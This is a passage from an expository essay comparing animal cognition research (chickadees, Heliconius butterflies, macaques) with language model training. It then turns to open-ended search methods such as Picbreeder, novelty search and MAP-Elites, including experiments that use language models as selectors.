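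The chickadees therefore meet all three conditions for selection on a cognitive trait: variation, inheritance and an effect on fitness. Few other species clearly do. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, note that studies of heritability in wild animals are scarce and have mixed results. Learning ability showed no significant heritable variation in Australian magpies, for example. Even in chickadees, the evidence shows selection acting today, and researchers have to infer that similar selection produced the birds' memory.

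### Butterflies that remember colors better than smells

*Heliconius* butterflies of Central and South America eat pollen, which their close relatives don't. They can follow regular routes between the same scattered plants for weeks or months. Mushroom bodies are the parts of an insect's brain most involved in learning and memory. In *Heliconius*, they are about four times as large, compared with the rest of the brain, as they are in those close relatives. Most of the extra volume processes visual input.

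Earlier experiments had shown that *Heliconius* butterflies have an advantage in visual memory. In *Enhanced long-term memory and increased mushroom body plasticity in Heliconius butterflies*, six species learned to associate food with a yellow or purple feeder. After eight days without those colors, *Heliconius* butterflies remembered which color was linked to food better than the other species did.

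Hodge, Alcalde Anton and colleagues repeated the test with smells in *Modality-specific long-term memory enhancement in Heliconius butterflies* (2025). They trained two *Heliconius* species and two related species for four days to choose between lemongrass and orange, generally rewarding whichever smell a butterfly had not preferred at first. All four species learned equally well. After eight days they had forgotten some of the training but still chose the rewarded smell more often than chance, and *Heliconius* did no better than the others.

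The researchers also tested whether *Heliconius* simply pays more attention to colors. They taught butterflies a combination of color and smell, then paired the rewarded color with the unrewarded smell to see which cue the butterflies followed. The species did not differ significantly, so a difference in attention is a less likely explanation. However, one *Heliconius* species did favor color, and the test might have missed a small difference between species.

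The butterflies are good evidence that evolution can improve one kind of memory without changing another, which supports Barton and Barrett's view that memory and the senses evolve together. The evidence for the cause is weaker, because the *Heliconius* species share a common ancestor. Their improved memory may have evolved only once, along with pollen feeding, a longer life and larger mushroom bodies, and we can't tell from a single event which of these changes caused the others. The tests also used colored feeders, while the butterflies probably find their way by landmarks.

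### Two macaque societies

Rhesus macaques have steep dominance hierarchies and intense aggression, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more alliances. The two species are similar in body size, brain size and group structure, so comparing them is a natural test of whether competition or cooperation promotes social intelligence.

Schwob and colleagues tested 60 rhesus and 40 Barbary macaques, all male, with a human demonstrator:

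- In the gaze test, she looked up or down, and the researchers recorded whether the monkey looked up.
- In the knowledge test, she watched a fruit move into one of two boxes and then reached into that box or the empty one.
- In the goal test, she reached for one of two objects. After the objects had changed places, she reached for the same object again or for the other one.

Across both species, monkeys looked up in 37.5% of the trials in which the demonstrator looked up and 14% of those in which she looked down. The last two tests rely on the assumption that monkeys look longer at events they don't expect. Monkeys watched for 4.0 seconds when she reached into the wrong box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the right one. The effect in the goal test was small and appeared only when the researchers combined the data from both species. The species did not differ significantly in how they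 responded to the two kinds of trial in any of the tests.

Rhesus macaques were bolder than Barbary macaques. About 41% of rhesus macaques approached an unfamiliar toy, compared with 7.5% of Barbary macaques, but bolder monkeys did no better or worse on the social tests. *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive* also links social style to temperament.

About 35% of Barbary macaques passed all three social tests, compared with 12% of rhesus macaques. But a monkey passed the knowledge test if it looked even slightly longer at the unexpected event, which would happen about half the time by chance. Barbary macaques also had somewhat higher pass rates on each test. If passing one test had no bearing on passing another, we would expect about 25% of Barbary macaques and 15% of rhesus macaques to pass all three. So part of the gap comes from the combined effect of small differences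 in pass rates on each test.

Schwob and colleagues suggest that competition and cooperation may each favor the same social skills, since knowing what others see can help an animal outwit them or work with them. A simpler explanation is that the two macaque species are close relatives and may both have kept abilities their common ancestor already had. Comparing more macaque species, while accounting for how closely they are related, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

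### Are better learners fitter?

If selection shaped these abilities, individuals with better cognition should often survive longer or leave more offspring. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of 26 species that tested this. The studies reported 211 relationships between a cognitive score and some measure of fitness:

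| Result | Relationships | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | 149 | 71% |
| Better performance, higher fitness | 48 | 23% |
| Better performance, lower fitness | 14 | 7% |

The 71% is a share of relationships, not studies, since one study could report many. It also doesn't mean that cognition has no effect in 71% of cases. If every relationship were real but each study had only a 30% chance of detecting it, about 70% of the results would still be non-significant.

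Chance alone probably doesn't explain the positive results either. At the usual significance threshold, 211 tests of relationships that didn't exist would produce about 10 false positives, roughly half in each direction. But researchers may have been more likely to publish positive results. Larger samples were less likely to show a significant relationship, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if most of the effects were real. About 69% of the significant relationships were also restricted in some way, such as applying to only one sex.

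Links with survival were more common than links with reproduction. Madden and colleagues think weak measurement may explain this, because the best measures of reproduction covered only one year's young, while many of the species breed for several years. Past selection may also have removed the variation a study would need. If every animal in a population already has a useful ability, that ability can't explain why some do better than others.

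The review therefore gives little support to the idea that selection steadily favors smarter animals, and its negative results suggest that quick learning or a good memory sometimes has drawbacks. But it doesn't overturn the chickadee findings, which concern an ability with an obvious use. Many other studies used abstract tests, and scores on those may have little to do with the decisions that affect an animal's survival.

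### Macphail's null hypothesis

A fish might fail an intelligence test because it cannot see the cue, cannot make the response, or does not want the reward. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that once researchers allowed for such factors, they had too little evidence to conclude that non-human vertebrates differ in intelligence.

This is a null hypothesis, a default that stands until evidence counts against it. Failing to reject it doesn't show that a goldfish and a chimpanzee are equally intelligent. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a critic can nearly always suggest another difference in perception or motivation that an experiment didn't rule out.

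Some evidence counts against it. Sol and colleagues note that pigeons can master complex tasks, apparently by processes similar to those of crows, but learn them more slowly and apply them less successfully to new problems. Balakhonov and Rose cite a direct comparison in which monkeys held about two items in working memory and pigeons about one. But other methods gave about four for monkeys and two for pigeons, so the test can affect the result as much as the species does. Even with the same procedure, the two species may not see the display equally well or care equally about the reward.

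Triki and colleagues recently made a proposal similar to Macphail's. Relative to body size, fish have brains about a tenth as large as those of birds and mammals, yet they can perform some of the same cognitive tasks. Triki and colleagues suggest that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar levels of cognitive ability, and that life on land required larger brains mainly for sensing and movement.

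Barton and Barrett agree that the senses and movement explain much of the variation in brain size. But they reject the next step in the arguments of Triki and colleagues and of Macphail, because they don't think researchers can subtract an animal's senses and body and find a quantity of intelligence left over. In their view, vertebrates may think in very different ways even if no fair test can rank them.

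The butterfly experiments suggest a more modest way to compare species. If two species learn a cue about equally well but one remembers it longer, poor eyesight or a weak appetite is less likely to explain the difference in memory. Similar experiments with vertebrates could reveal differences in particular abilities, though they wouldn't show that one species is more intelligent overall.

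## How far does the comparison between training and evolution hold?

Chickadees with better memory for hidden food are more likely to survive the winter. Language models face no such test, and in November 2025 Karpathy argued that such differences put them in a different part of the space of intelligences from animals. Animal minds were shaped by pressure to keep a body alive, reproduce, and deal with allies and enemies. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Developers then train them on sets of problems and choose between versions partly by A/B testing, in which they give different versions to different groups of users and compare how much each version is used. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution".

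He thinks this also explains why models' abilities are so uneven. He argues that animals die if they fail at any of their many tasks, which favors general ability, while a model doesn't die when it fails. This overstates how evenly selection improves animals' abilities. *Heliconius* butterflies, for instance, are better than their relatives at remembering colors, but not smells.

Karpathy adds that language models remain partly rooted in animal intelligence because they absorb what people have made. Human writing is full of fear, status and friendship, and a model that imitates it could pick up traits shaped by pressures that never acted on the model itself. Training a model under different pressures from those that shaped animals therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have a different kind of mind.

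### Possible minds and shared constraints

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Shanahan describes this space as containing every biological mind on Earth, any extraterrestrial ones, minds that could have evolved but never did, and all the AI systems people might build. He uses it to ask which properties have to occur together. For example, a machine might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer.

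The idea is less helpful for judging how far apart two minds are, because the answer depends on which properties we compare. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes addition much as a schoolchild would but performs it differently.

In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) contrast two extreme views of this space. One is the writer Kevin Kelly's prediction that engineers will create "artificial aliens", which fits Stephen Jay Gould's view that evolution would produce different minds if it ran again. The other is that physical and mathematical constraints keep leading evolution and engineering to the same few designs. Solé and Seoane lean toward the second view and point to three shared designs:

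- threshold units, which respond when their combined input is strong enough. Neurons and artificial units work this way, and so do the networks of genes that control cells;
- hierarchical processing, in which early stages of vision detect edges and later stages detect shapes and objects;
- economical wiring, which keeps most connections short.

Some of this similarity comes from copying, as Solé and Seoane acknowledge. Researchers deliberately modeled the first artificial neurons on biological ones. Edge detection is better evidence of convergence, because networks often learn it without anyone building it in, and edges are among the simplest informative features of natural images.

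The wiring example follows Rent's rule, which says that a block of N units has about

C = k × Nᵖ

connections to the rest of the system, where k is the average number of connections per unit and p is between 0 and 1. With k = 4 and p = 0.75, a block of 16 units has 32 outside connections and a block of 256 units has 256, so the block grows 16-fold but its outside connections only 8-fold. Brains and computer chips both fit the rule. But it constrains the chip, not the language model running on it.

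Networks built from the same kinds of unit can also use different methods. The clock and pizza networks, for example, add numbers in different ways.

### Six differences that could affect variety

Evolution and training differ in several ways that could affect how varied their products are. The last column gives the effect we would expect each difference to have on variety between AI models, if nothing else changed.

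| | Evolution | Training of language models | Expected variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niches | Each species has its own | Developers aim at many of the same tasks | Less |
| Bodies | Many kinds of senses and limbs | Mostly text and images | Less |
| Lineages | Populations separate and stay apart | Models share data and sometimes a pretrained base | Less |
| Competitors | Rivals and predators adapt | Most problem sets stay the same | Less |
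| Cost of computation | Brain tissue uses scarce energy | The developer pays, but the objective often ignores the cost | Unclear |
| Selector | Survival and reproduction | Raters, tests and users | Less, if they want the same things |

Researchers have tested some of these expectations in simulations and small networks, but hardly at all in large language models.

### Different eyes for different tasks

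The clearest test of niches is *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), which simulated the evolution of eyes in animals that each had a single task. Every population started from an animal with one eye and one light receptor. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the number of eyes, their positions and their receptors. An untrained neural network learned to control each new animal by reinforcement learning, and the animal's average reward after learning was its fitness.

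In one task, the animals had to move through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most had seven eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. In another task, they had to tell food from similar-looking poison, and they evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Tiwary and colleagues ran each task five times with different random seeds and report consistent results, so the variety in eyes came from the difference between tasks.

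Because the maze was essentially flat, the researchers let the animals in it add receptors only along a horizontal row, while the food-seekers' eyes grew into grids of 15 by 15. This restriction explains some of the gap between 4 and 225 receptors, but not the differences in the number or placement of the eyes.

A further experiment kept the food task the same but changed which mutations were possible. When only pupil size could change, the animals evolved near-pinhole eyes, which gave sharp but dark images. From generation 30, the eye's optical material could also change, and the animals evolved focusing lenses and larger pupils. The same objective produced different eyes depending on which mutations were possible. Larger neural networks also improved performance only if the eyes became sharper too.

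Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the study, says in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that combining vision with learning "much more closely approximates how biology really works" than older simulations did. However, the study measured the animals' eyes rather than their ways of thinking, and each animal had only one task, whereas developers train a language model on thousands. Tiwary and colleagues leave the study of animals with several conflicting tasks to future work.

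Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* proposes that some AI systems develop without human guidance, in places such as the surface of the moon or deep ocean trenches, where they would have their own problems to solve. If they still arrived at our mathematical concepts, that would count against the view that people invented those concepts for human purposes. There is a small precedent in AlphaZero, which arrived at values for chess pieces close to the textbook ones, although people had given it the rules.

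### Lineages, competitors and costs

Language models rarely have the isolation that lets animal populations drift apart. Evolution strategies don't create separate lineages either, despite the name, because they combine each round's changes into one central model. In the closest test of shared ancestry, Kwok and colleagues found that copies of a pretrained network diverged much less after a small change than copies of an untrained one. This supports the expectation in the table, but the copies differed far less than two companies' models do.

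When competitors adapt to each other, a rare strategy can have an advantage. If most players choose rock, paper wins until it becomes common, and then scissors does better. A fixed set of math problems gives rare methods no such advantage, because a method that works today will still work tomorrow. In self-play the opponent does adapt, yet each AlphaZero run settled on one main reply to the Ruy Lopez. The opponent there is a copy of the same program, so the result is weak evidence about competition between separate lineages. Tiwary and colleagues suggest simulating predators and prey.

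Limits on computation could make brains and AI systems either more alike or more varied. If small networks have fewer workable solutions, as Cao and Yamins suggested, scarce energy should make brains more alike, while plentiful computation should let AI systems vary more. But in experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger networks were more alike than smaller ones. Tight limits can also favor a different method. In work by Tiwary and colleagues, remembering more past images partly made up for an animal's smaller network.

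### Pictures that nobody set out to make

People do much of the selecting in AI, and whether this reduces variety may depend on whether they share a target. On Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, users bred pictures by picking one or more parents from a set of 15, and the site then produced a new set with random mutations. Anyone could publish a picture or continue from someone else's.

A small neural network draws each picture by computing the color of each point from its position and its distance from the center. The site's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with simple networks, then changes their weights and occasionally adds units and connections. One famous picture, a skull, took 74 generations to appear. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, which someone trying to breed a skull would probably have rejected.

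In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the skull's network with one that learned the picture directly. They rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network of the same design from random weights, using gradient descent to match the color of every point.

The two networks draw nearly the same skull but build it differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The other network has no clear symmetry until its last layer. Changing some individual weights in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while similar changes in the other network distort the picture.

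Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. The function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V, shows what fracture means. Two small networks can both produce it:

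unified: y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

fractured: y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1

Raising k makes both arms of the V steeper. In the second network, a and b have to change separately, because nothing in it represents the fact that the arms match. If changing a also bent the left arm, the network would be entangled as well.

Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features are discovered matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between generations 20 and 36, so later features could build on it. Gradient descent instead fitted a network directly to the finished picture, and that network learned the two sides separately. Language models may have a similar problem, because pretraining mixes arithmetic with calculus. A model might develop a separate kind of arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse.

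The comparison is good evidence that systems with identical behaviour can have very different representations. It doesn't identify the cause, because the two processes differed in optimizer, target, growth and selector. An earlier paper, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011), kept the optimizer the same. It used Picbreeder's own algorithm and type of network, but replaced the users with a program that selected for resemblance to one of six pictures that users had already bred. The algorithm produced much larger networks than the originals for the simpler pictures and failed on the more complex ones.

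The algorithm can't simply have been too weak, since it had produced the same pictures before. But Woolley and Stanley also removed the human selectors when they added a target. People's liking for symmetry may have mattered as much as their lack of a common goal.

### Would large models show the same problem?

A network that learns one skull gets no evidence that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of skulls might give it a unified representation, and they describe their pictures as a toy domain. They also looked for signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They suggest that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for different objects. But they made only three attempts at each question, so the mistakes could also have come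 from a single unreliable mechanism.

Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 has been cited as a sign of fractured representation, because it relies partly on a rough estimate. That reading is doubtful, because Claude also reuses one addition feature across very different kinds of text, as we would expect if its representation of addition were unified.

Other experiments suggest that gradient descent can do better than it did with the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset its weights to random values, and retrained it. Some of its units became symmetrical. They also started with densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. The result depended on a suitable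 number of layers, and three other ways of removing weights didn't work. However, the networks were small, and a vision-language model judged how well the pictures survived changes to the weights.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for making that activity easy to compress as well as for doing its task. This produced more regular representations of a Picbreeder butterfly, so open-ended search doesn't seem necessary to get them.

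They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Such networks often fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the added reward, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with the usual penalty on large weights alone. That count excludes the steps needed to train the method's second network.

A well-organized representation may also make later learning easier. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture or graph, first to produce a variation and then to restore the original, and checked the rest for damage. Networks with unified representations forgot substantially less, provided the variation suited their organization and wasn't too large.

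Lehman and Stanley also point out that the same data can have more than one good representation. Between −1 and 1, the V of y = |x| could equally be part of a repeating zigzag. Two networks could each represent the V in a unified way and still disagree outside that range, so better representations needn't be more alike.

Most of the evidence that these representations matter in practice comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both the skull study and the compression study. Nobody has yet shown comparable differences between two large language models that behave the same way.

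### How selecting for difference can solve a maze

Picbreeder's users kept pictures that interested them, whether or not the pictures resembled anything. Novelty search automates part of this process by rewarding behaviour only for being different from what came before. The standard illustration is a maze in which the direct route towards the goal leads to a dead end.

Suppose a robot starts 10 meters south of its goal. A corridor runs straight toward the goal but ends at a wall 2 meters short of it. The open route goes 6 meters east, 10 meters north and 6 meters back west. Selection for the goal keeps the robots that finish nearest to it. A robot that reaches the first corner of the open route is 11.7 meters from the goal, farther than when it started. A robot on the open route is closer to the goal than one at the end of the corridor only in the last 2 of its 22 meters, and selection will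 usually discard it long before then.

Novelty search works differently:

1. Run each robot and record where it stops.
2. Measure the average distance from that point to the nearest stopping points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones.
3. Make mutated copies of the robots with the highest averages, and add new kinds of stopping point to the archive.
4. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the goal.

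If earlier robots stopped 7, 7.5 and 8 meters up the corridor, two new robots might score as follows:

| New robot stops | Distance to goal | Average distance to two nearest earlier stops |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 meters up the corridor | 2.2 meters | 0.25 meters |
| 4 meters along the open route | 10.8 meters | 8.3 meters |

Selection for the goal keeps the first robot, and novelty search keeps the second. Once many robots have stopped along the eastern passage, the next new places are farther along the route, so the search eventually reaches the goal without rewarding closeness to it. Woolley and Stanley report that in experiments by Lehman and Stanley, novelty search solved deceptive mazes more often and more quickly than selection for the goal, and with simpler networks.

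The maze's walls help by limiting how many new places robots can reach. In an open field, robots could keep finding new places forever without coming near the goal. The designer also has to decide what counts as different. If the archive recorded the robots' speeds instead of their stopping points, it might fill with robots that moved at different speeds but stopped in the same dead end.

Quality-diversity algorithms look for good solutions of many kinds. One of them, MAP-Elites, could handle the maze like this:

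1. Divide the floor into squares, with room to store one robot for each.
2. Choose a stored robot at random, make a mutated copy and run it.
3. Find the square where the copy stops.
4. Store the copy if the square is empty or if it got there faster than the robot already stored, and repeat.

A slow robot in the eastern passage now competes only with others that stop in the same square, somewhat as animals compete mainly within their own niche. This produces a collection of robots, one for each place they can reach, which could still be useful if someone moved the goal. The diverse AlphaZero players were based on a similar idea.

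Neither method is always necessary. After Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network into ordinary layers, gradient descent reproduced the skull without any reward for difference, so a goal that misleads one optimizer may be easy for another to reach.

### Can language models do the selecting?

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* by Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) describes how researchers now use language models in all the main steps of quality-diversity search: the models pick interesting results, decide which results are different, and write the variations when the search is for text or code. This makes such searches possible where nobody can define "interesting" in a formula, but the variety they produce then depends on what the model treats as interesting and different.

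Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures instead of people. The models saw 15 pictures at a time, chose parents for 20 generations, and then published a picture that others could continue from. The researchers judged the human collection more varied and evocative. People also seemed to take bigger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A comparable model line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car.

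The researchers also assigned the models different personalities, which another language model had written. The table shows how widely the published pictures were spread in appearance and in meaning, where higher numbers mean more variety:

| Who selected | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Model without an assigned personality | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 |
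| 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

Without personalities, the models' choices produced no clear gain in variety over random ones, although the resulting pictures looked slightly more like recognizable objects. Using many personalities did increase variety, which fits the idea that selectors with different preferences preserve more alternatives. But the collections also gained nondescript and noisy pictures, which these measures can count as variety. Making a quarter of the choices random also increased variety, while showing the models more of their own history sometimes reduced it.

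A model that judges what counts as different can also be fooled, and this seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' math experiment.
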